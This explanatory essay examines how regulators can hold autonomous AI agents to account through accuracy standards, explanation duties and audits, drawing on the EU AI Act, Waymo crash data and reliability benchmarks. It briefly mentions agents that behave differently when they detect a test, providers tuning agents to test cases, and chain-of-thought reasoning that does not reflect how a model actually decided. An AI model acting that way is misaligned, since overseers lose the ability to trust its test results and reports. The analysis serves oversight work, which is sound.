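# Regulating autonomous AI systems with accuracy standards, explanations and periodic audits

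## Autonomous systems and the three regulatory tools

An autonomous AI system makes decisions and carries them out without human approval of each one. Self-driving vehicles are the familiar physical example. In offices, the usual example is the AI agent, an autonomous system built on a language model, which plans steps and uses software tools to reach a goal that a person has set. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini et al., 2026) reports that organisations now use agents in customer service, recruitment, clinical decision support and the management of critical infrastructure.

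Regulators have three main tools for holding organisations to account for autonomous AI systems. They can set standards of accuracy or performance, impose duties to explain, and require periodic audits. The main alternative to all three is monitoring, which is checking a system's actions continuously or nearly so while it is in use. Lawmakers developed the three tools before AI existed, for factories, banks and professions, where a person either made the decision or could be asked about it afterwards.

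### What changes when the system acts

The law needs little adjustment for AI systems that only analyse and present information, because a person still makes the final decision. The firm has to use training and procedures to guard against the risk that this person starts approving the system's output without scrutiny. Regulation becomes harder when the system can also carry out its decisions. For such systems, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, distinguish goal autonomy from solution autonomy. The person keeps goal autonomy and decides what the agent should achieve. The agent has solution autonomy, which means it chooses how to achieve the goal, changes its approach as new information arrives, can enlist other AI systems, and deals directly with outside systems, for instance to make a payment.

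A hypothetical insurer uses an AI agent to settle 10,000 claims a week without human approval. Managers set the goal of paying valid claims promptly and refusing invalid ones. The agent decides which documents to request, which databases to search, how much to offer and when to send the money. Human staff doing the same work settle 2% of claims wrongly, or 200 in every 10,000. The regulator is also concerned with severe errors, which are unlawful or cannot be undone, such as refusing a claim because of the claimant's ethnicity. It wants fewer than 1 severe error per 10,000 claims, which for this insurer means fewer than one a week on average.

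A manager who approves an AI agent's goal has not necessarily approved how the agent pursues it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) illustrates this with a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude try to run an office vending machine at a profit. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock competently, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and the business lost money. A later version with better models and oversight did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. Models have improved a great deal since, so the losses are a poor guide to what an agent would do today. The more useful finding for a regulator is that the system's good record in one office did not carry over to another.

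Firms already answer for employees who choose their own means, but Reed and colleagues find the analogy between such employees and AI agents incomplete. An agent does not reach decisions as a person does, and its tolerance for risk may differ from the firm's in ways that are hard to spot. Reed and colleagues also say that agents only mimic causal reasoning, which is more contestable, but their argument does not depend on it. It requires only that a claims manager's long experience of human mistakes is an unreliable guide to an agent's mistakes.

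### The three instruments

A performance standard sets how well a system must do, measured by results, but doesn't prescribe the method. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of outputs or tasks that a system gets right against an agreed answer. Reliability is broader and covers how consistently and predictably the system performs across repeated runs and changed conditions, and how bad its failures are. Suppose an agent wrongly settles 150 claims a week but is still more accurate than the insurer's staff. If five of those errors are severe and the regulator allows one severe error a week, the agent makes five times the permitted number.

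A duty to explain requires an organisation to give reasons for what its system did. A claimant may want those reasons to contest a refusal, and a regulator may want them to find the cause of a failure. Both need a faithful explanation, one that states what actually produced the decision. A language model can give fluent reasons for almost anything, so anyone who writes such a duty must also consider how to verify that the reasons are true.

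An audit is an examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria at a given time, by someone who did not build it. An auditor might run the claims agent on old claims with known answers, or examine the insurer to find out who reads the complaints, who can switch the agent off, and whether anyone has ever done so. Either way, the findings describe only the time of the audit. Afterwards, the provider may update the model, or fraudsters may learn which false claims the agent accepts. Any change in a system's behaviour after its last test is called drift, whatever the cause.

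### Rules on results, methods and management

Coglianese and Lazer (2003) set out a theory for choosing among regulatory instruments two decades before AI agents. *Management-Based Regulation* sorts rules by the stage of a firm's activity at which government intervenes. Performance-based regulation applies to outputs. For example, it may limit workers' exposure to a chemical and let the employer decide how to meet the limit. Technology-based regulation applies to the acting stage and prescribes the equipment or the steps. Management-based regulation applies at the earlier planning stage and requires the firm to study its own hazards and write its own controls.

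An example from food safety shows how the management approach works. American inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, which misses most microbial contamination. Under the newer rules, a meat processor draws a flow chart of its process, lists the hazards at each stage, and identifies the points at which it can control them. For each point, it sets a limit, a way to check it, and a correction for when the limit is breached. The firm must keep records that inspectors may read, but it doesn't need prior approval for the plan. Rules on chemical accidents follow the same pattern and add a compliance audit every three years. A looser Massachusetts law requires firms to write a plan to reduce their use of toxic chemicals but doesn't require them to carry it out.

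Coglianese and Lazer observe that any of these approaches would work if research, monitoring and enforcement cost nothing. Because they do cost money, the choice depends on how expensive it is for government to measure the results and on how much the regulated firms differ from one another and change over time.

| | Firms alike, technology stable | Firms differ, or technology changes |
|---|---|---|
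| Results cheap to measure | Rules on results or on methods | Rules on results |
| Results costly to measure | Rules on methods | Management-based rules |

These conditions apply with other things equal, and Coglianese and Lazer allow exceptions. For the claims agent, they support different rules for different kinds of error. Agents differ from firm to firm and change within months, so a rule prescribing methods would soon be out of date. Staff can count ordinary mistakes fairly cheaply by reworking a sample of claims, so a rule on results suits these mistakes. Severe errors are so rare that a sample will usually contain none, which under the theory is a reason to use management-based rules for them.

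Performance standards, explanations and audits do not correspond one to one with these kinds of rule. A performance standard is a rule on results. An audit checks compliance with a rule, and it matters most under management-based regulation, where much of what there is to check is the firm's plans and records. Duties to explain are a form of disclosure, which Coglianese and Lazer classify by its purpose. If the purpose is to inform the public, disclosure is itself the goal, and the regulator still has to choose how to get firms to disclose. If the purpose is to make managers attend to the harm they cause, disclosure is an elementary form of management-based regulation.

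Coglianese and Lazer assume for the sake of analysis that a firm can generally work out how to prevent harm more easily than government can, and the whole scheme depends on this assumption. It is more plausible for a food processor, which knows its own production line, than for an insurer that rents its AI agent from a technology company and may know rather little about the agent.

### Three assumptions that autonomy upsets

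Reed and colleagues, writing in July 2026, find that premise and two others built into current regulation. Regulators assume that a firm knows and controls the risks of its own activity, that human competence needs no precise standard because other humans can recognise it, and that the firm can give reasons for what it did. The study is a legal analysis of four regimes (UK rules on online platforms, data protection, UK financial services and the EU's AI Act) and does not measure how firms or agents behave. Microsoft, which sells AI and cloud services, funded the project that produced it. The authors take responsibility for their views, and their main proposal, to extend regulation to AI suppliers, would do little to reduce Microsoft's regulatory burden. Their suggestion that the major AI providers could use their expertise to analyse system-wide risks in the regulator's place may deserve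 closer scrutiny.

Knowledge of the risks is split between the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system and supplies it to others, and the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use in its own work. The provider of the claims agent knows how the model tends to fail but not what insurers will do with it. The insurer, as deployer, knows its policies and customers and may never hear of a weakness that the provider found in testing. Often another company sits between them and adapts the general model for the insurance trade, understanding each end only in part. (Reed and colleagues call this middle company the "deployer" and the insurer the "user".)

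Some of this ignorance exists because suppliers keep what they know confidential. In other cases, the supplier may not realise that it has created a risk either. The most difficult risks arise from the combined choices of several companies. Suppose the provider trains the model to be accommodating, the middle company connects it to a payment system with no holding period, and the insurer instructs it to settle claims quickly. Each choice is defensible alone, but together they make the agent easy to defraud. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a model's provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once someone combines the model with particular tools in a particular setting.

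Contracts could help firms get some of the knowledge from their suppliers. The UK's financial regulator already requires firms that outsource work to secure disclosure and access from suppliers. But an insurer can only ask for information it knows it needs, and Reed and colleagues expect providers to resist making promises about behaviour they cannot predict. Deployers also have a perverse incentive to monitor less, because close monitoring produces evidence that they knew of a problem, and without that evidence they can plead ignorance.

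A regulator can hold the deployer liable for results regardless of what it knew, and authorities have done so. When the Dutch tax authority's scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, the tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection regulator rejected that defence. Strict responsibility of this kind settles who pays and gives the deployer a reason to seek knowledge, but no means of getting what the provider will not share. Reed and colleagues add that in practice it becomes closer to a due diligence requirement, because regulators are more lenient with firms that followed their guidance.

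The assumption about human competence is harder to notice because it normally works so well. A judge deciding whether a claims handler took reasonable care imagines being in the handler's position, or hears from other handlers. Nobody can do that for an agent. Reed and colleagues propose that, for now, an AI system should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. They cite the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, under which automated vehicles are meant to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. For the insurer, this would mean an error rate of no more than 2%. The same standard could set the limit on severe errors only if someone has counted how many the staff make. Otherwise, the regulator has to set that limit on other grounds.

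The insurer can ask a claims handler for the reasons behind a decision, compare the answers with the file and ask a colleague whether they make sense. People also misreport their own reasons, so the difference between a handler and an AI agent is one of degree. Still, Reed and colleagues hold that a language model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before its answer or action, need not be connected to how it reached the decision. An investigator who relies on that reasoning may correct the wrong fault.

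Reed and colleagues conclude that the existing instruments (required outcomes, guidelines and risk governance) are still appropriate, provided that regulation covers the supply chain, someone sets the standard that AI decisions must meet, and oversight shifts from reviewing systems afterwards to monitoring them as they run.

### All three instruments in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains all three tools. It bans some practices, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, imposes transparency duties on certain others and leaves the rest largely alone. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the large models that most agents run on. Agents have no category of their own, but the Act's definitions are broad enough to cover them, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*.

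Most of the substantive duties depend on the high-risk label. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by listed EU safety laws, or if its intended use falls within one of eight areas in the Act's Annex III, which include education and the administration of justice. Intended use is hard to pin down for an agent that can do many things. Gardhouse and colleagues report that, under draft Commission guidelines issued in May 2026, a provider of a general-purpose system avoids the label only if it consistently excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the other materials suggest otherwise.

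The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy", which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body (an independent organisation authorised to check conformity) periodically audits the provider's quality management system and may run further tests on the AI system. The annex does not set an interval between audits.

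These audits have a narrow reach. Under *Article 43* of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers of systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III check their own conformity without a notified body. Those points cover seven of the annex's eight areas, so biometrics is the only stand-alone area where an Annex VII audit can arise. Providers must also monitor their systems after sale. Much of this is what Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation, since the provider chooses the accuracy level, runs the quality system and, in most stand-alone cases, certifies the outcome.

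The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The Council approved the postponement on 29 June 2026, and the amending law took effect on 27 July, as White & Case reported in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By the time of that update, they had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

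The same amending law addresses the split of knowledge between companies. A company that changes an AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system should not be adapted for high-risk use.

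### Six questions for any instrument

A statute can include a regulatory tool that does little about the harm that prompted it. Six questions help to predict whether a tool will reduce that harm, and the claims agent serves as an example for each.

1. Does it measure the harm? An accuracy score gives a late payment and an unlawful refusal the same weight.
2. Can anyone check it? Staff who rework 500 randomly chosen claims a week would find about ten ordinary mistakes if the agent erred as often as people do. At the regulator's limit for severe errors they would come across one roughly every 20 weeks.
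3. Does it act in time? If a fault appears just after a yearly audit, the agent will settle about half a million claims before the next one.
4. Can the firm or the system game it? A provider may tune its agent to the test cases, and an agent may behave differently when it detects a test.
5. Can anyone act on the result? A claimant can use an explanation only if there is somewhere to appeal, and an audit finding changes little if the insurer cannot alter the model and the provider will not.
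6. What does it cost, and who pays? Having staff recheck all 10,000 claims would catch a great many errors, and would leave the insurer with little reason to use an agent.

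## Writing a performance standard

Writing a performance standard involves choosing what counts as success, what to compare the system with, what threshold to set, and how many tests to require. Article 15 of the EU AI Act leaves all four choices open. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, as well as robustness, cybersecurity and consistent performance throughout a system's life, and it lets the provider pick the metrics.

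Technical standards should eventually supply the detail. Reed and colleagues explain that when a provider follows the EU's harmonised standards, its system is presumed to comply with the Act. As of the European Parliament's October 2026 update, no harmonised standard covered accuracy. Gardhouse and colleagues add that neither the Act nor the prevailing technical standards define consistency. For now, a provider could declare 98% accuracy on test cases it chose itself, and a regulator would have no harmonised test method for checking the figure.

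### What counts as success

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that accuracy requires a right answer, which many agent tasks don't have. Article 15 suits an image classifier, which testers can score against labelled pictures. It is a poor fit for an agent that allocates limited housing assistance, because the agent must balance efficiency, equity and local priorities, and officials could reasonably defend several allocations. The consistency requirement doesn't help, because evaluators usually measure consistency as the variation in accuracy or robustness over time, which gives it the weaknesses of those measures.

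The claims agent does some work of each kind. Two experienced handlers will usually agree on whether a policy covers a burst pipe, but they may differ by several hundred pounds on what to offer for the ruined furniture. One solution is to have several handlers settle the same test claims separately and mark the agent wrong only when its offer falls outside their range. Reed and colleagues point out that professions already judge competence in a similar way, with doctors assessing doctors and academics assessing academics.

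Even where the right answer is clear, an agent can reach it by a bad method. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. The caller was the real customer, so no harm was done, but a thief who guessed a reference could exploit the same gap. A standard for the claims agent therefore needs rules about conduct, such as never paying into an account whose owner the agent hasn't verified, as well as rules about results. Testers should count breaches of the conduct rules separately from wrong settlements.

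Gardhouse and colleagues think robustness fits agents better than accuracy does, because it concerns whether behaviour stays stable as conditions change. They object that the Act treats robustness mainly as resilience to technical faults. The typical remedies are backup systems, blocks on low-confidence outputs and automatic shutdown. But an agent can do damage while every component is working. Adaptive pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, for example, raised margins through collusion, at drivers' expense. Article 9 of the Act, which requires continuous risk management, could catch some such failures, but it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by supplying information.

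Testing for robustness only partly avoids the need for a right answer. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing an agent's accuracy under altered conditions by its accuracy under normal ones, so the tester still has to know which answers are right. For a task like housing allocation, a tester could instead compare the agent's decisions with one another, for instance by rewording an application and checking that the outcome stays the same. This would expose arbitrary decisions but not consistent unfairness.

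### Measuring reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They devised twelve metrics for them, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | What it covers | How testers score it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task give the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost | Variation across identical runs |
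| Robustness | Whether performance survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Accuracy under the change divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks set constraints, and how badly | 1 minus the share of tasks with a violation times its average severity |

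The overall reliability score excludes safety because an average would hide the catastrophic harm done by an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes such harm in the remaining 1%.

To measure outcome consistency, a tester runs each of T tasks several times and records pₜ, the share of runs of task t that succeed. The score is:

C = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, but only 0.04 if it succeeds in three runs out of five. An airline agent with that record might grant a refund to three customers and refuse it to two others in identical circumstances.

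A related measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k runs of the same task. If pₜ is the true probability of success on each run, and the runs are independent, the average over all tasks is:

pass^k = (1/T) × Σ pₜᵏ

These measures can distinguish between two agents with the same accuracy. Suppose both get 90% of tasks right. Agent A has a 90% chance of success on every task, and each run is independent. Its pass^8, the chance that it succeeds on all eight runs of a task, is only 43% (0.9⁸), and its consistency score is 0.64. Agent B always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the other 10%, so its pass^8 is 90% and its consistency score is 1, the maximum.

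Agent B is easier to manage than agent A because an insurer could find the kind of claim it gets wrong and give those claims to a person, whereas agent A might get any claim wrong. But agent B's perfect score for consistency should not reassure a regulator. If the claims it always gets wrong come mostly from one ethnic group, its consistency makes the harm worse.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The researchers ran every task five times, with the randomness setting at zero wherever users can control it. They also reworded each instruction five ways, changed data formats, and made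 tools fail 20% of the time.

Over those 24 months, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, while overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and very small ones on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low across models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool failures well, but several lost accuracy when the researchers rephrased the instruction. Recent models broke fewer rules, but the most common violation on τ-bench was still a wrong charge or refund, the kind of mistake an insurer would worry about most.

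On τ-bench, most models' confidence scores did no better than chance at separating successes from failures. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest ability to tell them apart. This matters for an insurer that hopes to automate only the claims on which its agent is confident and send the rest to staff.

The evidence is limited to two benchmarks, one with only 26 usable tasks, and a single software set-up for each. An older language model, GPT-4o, judged the safety violations. Newer models have come out since, and the study can't show how consistent they are, so its measures will stay useful longer than its results.

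A more basic objection is that reliability improves automatically as accuracy rises, since an agent that is always right is always consistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds for a perfect agent but reply that agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. The objection is stronger for more accurate agents. The consistency score can lie anywhere between 0.04 and 1 at 60% accuracy, but it can't fall below about 0.92 at 98%. A separate minimum for consistency would therefore add a lot to a standard for a mediocre agent but rather little to one for the claims agent, where the severity of the remaining errors matters more.

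### Which humans to compare with

Judging AI systems against human performance, as Reed and colleagues propose, has practical advantages. Courts and regulators can take evidence from people who do the same work, and society already accepts the level of risk that comes with human workers. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a demanding version of this standard. Section 2 requires the Secretary of State to frame the principles for approving vehicles with the aim that approved vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", but it does not specify a crash rate.

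Driving also has the most data for this comparison. Waymo (2026), a robotaxi company, published its newest results on 24 September. They cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The figures for human drivers come from police-reported crashes in the same areas, weighted towards the places where Waymo's cars drive most. Both sets of figures include crashes regardless of fault.

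| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The intervals in the table come from an exact Poisson calculation on Waymo's crash counts, not from Waymo itself. They are slightly too narrow because they treat the human rate as known exactly. The interval for serious injuries is wide because it depends on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

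Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, but it publishes the data others need to repeat the calculation. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), provides a partial check. IIHS is a research body funded by American car insurers, and Waymo quotes its chief research officer under the heading "Safety Research Partners". The IIHS researchers examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicate reports and kept only crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

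On that basis, IIHS found 68% fewer crashes than human drivers had, and 81% fewer injury crashes. Applying the same Poisson method to the 64 Waymo crashes behind the 68% figure gives an interval of roughly 59% to 75%. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS found 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two studies cover different periods, adjust the human rate differently and count different kinds of crashes, so a regulator who sets a standard in terms of "crashes" has to specify which kinds count.

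Both studies find a large benefit that would be hard to explain away entirely. They also show the difficulties of using human drivers as the benchmark, starting with which drivers to choose. Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives in the same areas, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. That is the right comparison for estimating how the cars change road safety today, but it is easier to beat than the UK Act's "careful and competent" driver. Waymo says a crash rate for unimpaired, attentive drivers is hard to produce because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. Regulators therefore have no ready crash rate for the UK's standard.

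The insurer has an easier job, because it can identify its careful and competent handlers. If its staff as a whole settle 2% of claims wrongly and those with five years' experience settle 1% wrongly, holding the agent to the experienced handlers' rate halves the number of mistakes it may make. The staff average is the natural choice if the agent will replace the whole department, but a claimant whose file would otherwise have gone to an experienced handler could reasonably object to that standard.

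People's errors are also harder to count than a machine's. Waymo cites a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, and raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The gap is large enough that the conclusion holds either way, but such an adjustment could decide a closer comparison. The insurer's 2% may also be too low if it includes only the mistakes that customers complained about. A fair test would have the same reviewers reassess claims settled by the staff and by the agent, without knowing who settled each one.

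A standard that sets an error rate should also require firms to report how much work their systems do. Companies must report their driverless crashes to the federal regulator but not their mileage, so IIHS could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, which reports its mileage voluntarily. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works without mileage by comparing the mix of crash types. (ADS stands for automated driving system.) This method can show whether driverless cars have different kinds of crashes, but not whether they crash less often.

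Autonomous vehicles seem to fail differently from human drivers. By Waymo's count, its cars have 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers do, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury collisions. Front-to-rear collisions therefore make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about one in six for human drivers. Few people would object to this difference when every large category of injury crash is rarer. They would have more reason to object if the total fell but a particular kind of harm increased.

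If human handlers make two hundred mistakes a week, those mistakes are likely to be spread across many people with different habits, whereas the claims agent's two hundred might all come from misreading one policy clause and so affect the same group of customers every week. Reed and colleagues raise a similar concern about whole markets, since firms whose agents run on similar models may act alike without having agreed to. A standard of "as good as a human" should therefore apply to each important type of claim and claimant, as well as to the total.

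### Setting the threshold

Matching the staff would mean 98% accuracy, which still leaves 200 wrong settlements a week. Reed and colleagues expect regulators to start with human performance as the minimum and raise the standard as systems improve. They also allow for exceptions to that minimum, since society might accept a diagnostic system that is slightly worse than a specialist if specialists are scarce and the system greatly shortens the wait. An insurer with a long backlog could make the same argument for its agent, provided it can correct the extra mistakes afterwards.

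The threshold should also depend on whether anyone checks the output. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work before it takes effect. The same agent would be unacceptable if it acted alone.

Severe errors need their own limit, and few insurers will have reworked enough files to base it on their staff's record.

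Aviation regulators set limits according to the possible harm. Rabanser and colleagues note that certification aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. No test programme could include enough flying to confirm that directly, so regulators also set requirements for how manufacturers develop and check the software. These requirements become stricter as the possible harm increases. The limit for the claims agent is far less strict, so testing can confirm it, though at considerable cost.

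### How many tests

The simplest test for severe errors is to check a large number of claims and require that none contains one. If the true rate of severe errors is p, the chance of finding none in n independent claims is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, n must be large enough that this chance is at most 5% when p is 1 in 10,000. That takes about 30,000 claims with no severe errors, or three weeks of the insurer's work. Dividing three by the maximum acceptable rate gives approximately the number of claims needed.

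Somebody has to review all 30,000 claims, which at 15 minutes each takes 7,500 hours, or more than four years of one person's working time. If staff reworked 500 claims a week as a routine check, they would take more than a year to reach 30,000.

A test that allows no failures also fails many good agents. An agent with a true severe-error rate of 1 in 20,000 is twice as safe as the regulator requires, yet it has only a 22% chance of handling 30,000 claims without a severe error. The regulator can allow a few failures if it requires a larger sample. Allowing one severe error raises the required number to about 47,400 claims, and allowing two raises it to about 63,000. With two allowed, the same agent's chance of passing rises to 39%. An agent with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would pass the original test about 74% of the time, so a provider that wants to be fairly sure of passing has to build a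 system far safer than the limit.

Some severe errors cannot be detected from a single file. A refusal due to the claimant's ethnicity may look like an ordinary judgment about missing receipts. To find such cases, testers can submit pairs of claims that differ only in the claimant's name and compare the results. The reviewers' 30,000 files would not reveal this problem unless the test included such pairs.

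Comparing ordinary mistakes with those of staff takes fewer claims, but the regulator first has to decide how much worse the agent may be. No sample can prove that two error rates are exactly equal. Suppose the regulator will tolerate a difference of half a percentage point, which would allow the agent 250 wrong settlements a week instead of 200. It wants no more than a 5% chance of passing an agent that is worse by that margin. It also wants an 80% chance of passing an agent that is truly as good as the staff. The number of claims needed in each group is then:

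n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.005² ≈ 9,700

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the standard normal values for the 5% and 80% requirements. The staff and the agent would each have to settle about 9,700 claims, and reviewers would have to check them all.

Halving the margin to a quarter of a percentage point quadruples the sample, to about 38,800 claims in each group. A more accurate agent needs a much smaller sample. If its true error rate is 1.5%, about 2,100 claims in each group give the same 80% chance of passing with the original margin. The regulator should fix the margin before anyone sees the results, since a provider whose agent has narrowly failed can always argue for a slightly wider one.

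These calculations assume that reviewers mark the claims correctly, which is far from certain. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answers in the key. The agents' accuracy rose significantly once the faulty tasks were removed. If reviewers wrongly mark 2% of correct settlements as mistakes, a flawless agent will appear to have an error rate of 2%. A margin of half a percentage point means little unless the marking error is smaller than that.

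The calculations also treat each test claim as an independent draw from the claims the agent will meet in use. Thirty thousand variations on a few hundred old claims provide much less evidence than 30,000 separate ones. Mistakes can share a cause too, and a fault that affects only flood claims will not appear in a sample taken during a dry summer. The sample should therefore cover the whole range of claims, but even with a good sample, an agent may behave differently in tests than in real use.

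### Reliability profiles in finance

A regulator could combine these choices in a single document for each agent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for banks, insurers and other financial firms. Hsu, the lead author, is a former Acting Comptroller of the Currency, a senior US bank regulator. He and his co-authors say that American guidance has left a gap. In April 2026 the federal banking agencies issued guidance on managing model risk, SR 26-2, which does not cover generative and agentic AI.

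Each profile makes a limited claim about one deployed agent, including its model, tools and permissions. It states how much the agent does without approval, the setting it works in, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls contain it. The profile for the claims agent might state that it reliably settles household claims of up to £5,000 without approval, can't change a customer's policy, and stops when it encounters suspected fraud. If the agent acts outside those bounds, the profile's claim no longer holds.

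Hsu and colleagues reject a single overall score. They propose that firms set minimum results, or "floors", before testing begins. An agent that failed a safety floor would get no tested profile, however good its average. Following Rabanser and colleagues, testers would run tasks repeatedly and report separate results for consistency, robustness, rule-breaking and recovery from failure. The test scenarios would include unclear instructions, broken tools, hostile inputs and requests outside the agent's permitted work.

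This format suits the claims agent well because it keeps 200 ordinary mistakes from obscuring one unlawful refusal. But Hsu and colleagues leave the hardest choices, the minimum results and the number of runs, to each test plan, so two insurers could hold profiles of the same form with very different limits for severe errors. A regulator would still have to set or approve those limits. The proposal is also a working draft and comes partly from people at MLCommons, the non-profit that sponsors the profiles.

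Its most useful feature may be the expiry rule. A profile lasts for a stated period and lists the changes that cancel it early or require partial retesting. A new version of the model cancels it if the change could alter the behaviour that testers measured. This is sensible because the old results come from a system the insurer no longer runs, but it means the insurer has to check a new sample each time. If the provider updates the model every three months and each update requires a full retest for severe errors, the insurer has to check 120,000 claims a year, nearly a quarter of those its agent settles.

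## Checking that test results hold in real use

An AI agent that passes its tests for handling insurance claims may still do badly in real use. The test may measure something other than the job, or the model may have learned the answers in advance. Real claimants may behave differently from those in the test. The agent or its maker may also act differently when someone is checking. These problems need different remedies, and fixing one often doesn't fix the others.

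### Tests that measure something else

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports conclusions about the ability the tester wants to measure. For example, a high mark in an insurance law exam is weak evidence that an AI agent will refuse the right claims. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Only 53% of the benchmark papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks.

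More than a quarter of the benchmarks relied at least partly on whatever questions were easiest to obtain. Bean and colleagues cite a benchmark that reuses questions from a maths exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model could score well and still fail on harder ones. An insurer would make the same mistake if it tested its agent only on old claims with undisputed outcomes, because those were probably the easiest to settle. The review's percentages are a rough guide, because it stops at 2024 and omits companies' unpublished tests. Pairs of reviewers also agreed only moderately.

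A benchmark may also leave out the most dangerous abilities altogether. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six well-known question-and-answer benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Only five questions covered autonomy, and none covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) overstates this finding when it says that the "entire public benchmark corpus" contains nothing on those last three abilities.

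Prandi and colleagues left out coding tests and say that other safety tests exist, some of them confidential. A multiple-choice question could hardly show whether an agent evades oversight. Their result is good evidence that a provider can't demonstrate safety with these six benchmarks, but it doesn't show that nobody tests for the missing abilities.

Caban's main argument is that errors compound in tests of agents. Such a test often has three stages: someone writes the tasks, a language model plays the customer, and an automatic grader marks the result. If V₁, V₂ and V₃ are the validity of each stage on a scale from 0 to 1, he proposes that:

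V(total) ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

Stages with validity of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.75 would give a total of at most 0.42, although none of them looks disastrous alone.

Caban collects evidence of problems at every stage. In the airline part of τ-bench, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks, because the right response is sometimes to leave a booking alone. In the retail part, agents' success rates differed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. The simulated customers also predicted real results less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. A regulator checking for discrimination would therefore have less reliable evidence about the group it most needed to check.

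Automatic graders can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. Caban gives the example of a grader that checks answers about the capital of France for the word "Paris", and so would accept an answer stating that Paris is not the capital. High agreement with human reviewers can also mislead. If the claims agent settles 98% of claims correctly, a grader that approves everything will agree with the reviewers 98% of the time and catch none of the week's 200 mistakes. Some measures of agreement correct for chance, but 26 of the 55 papers in Caban's survey reported none of these.

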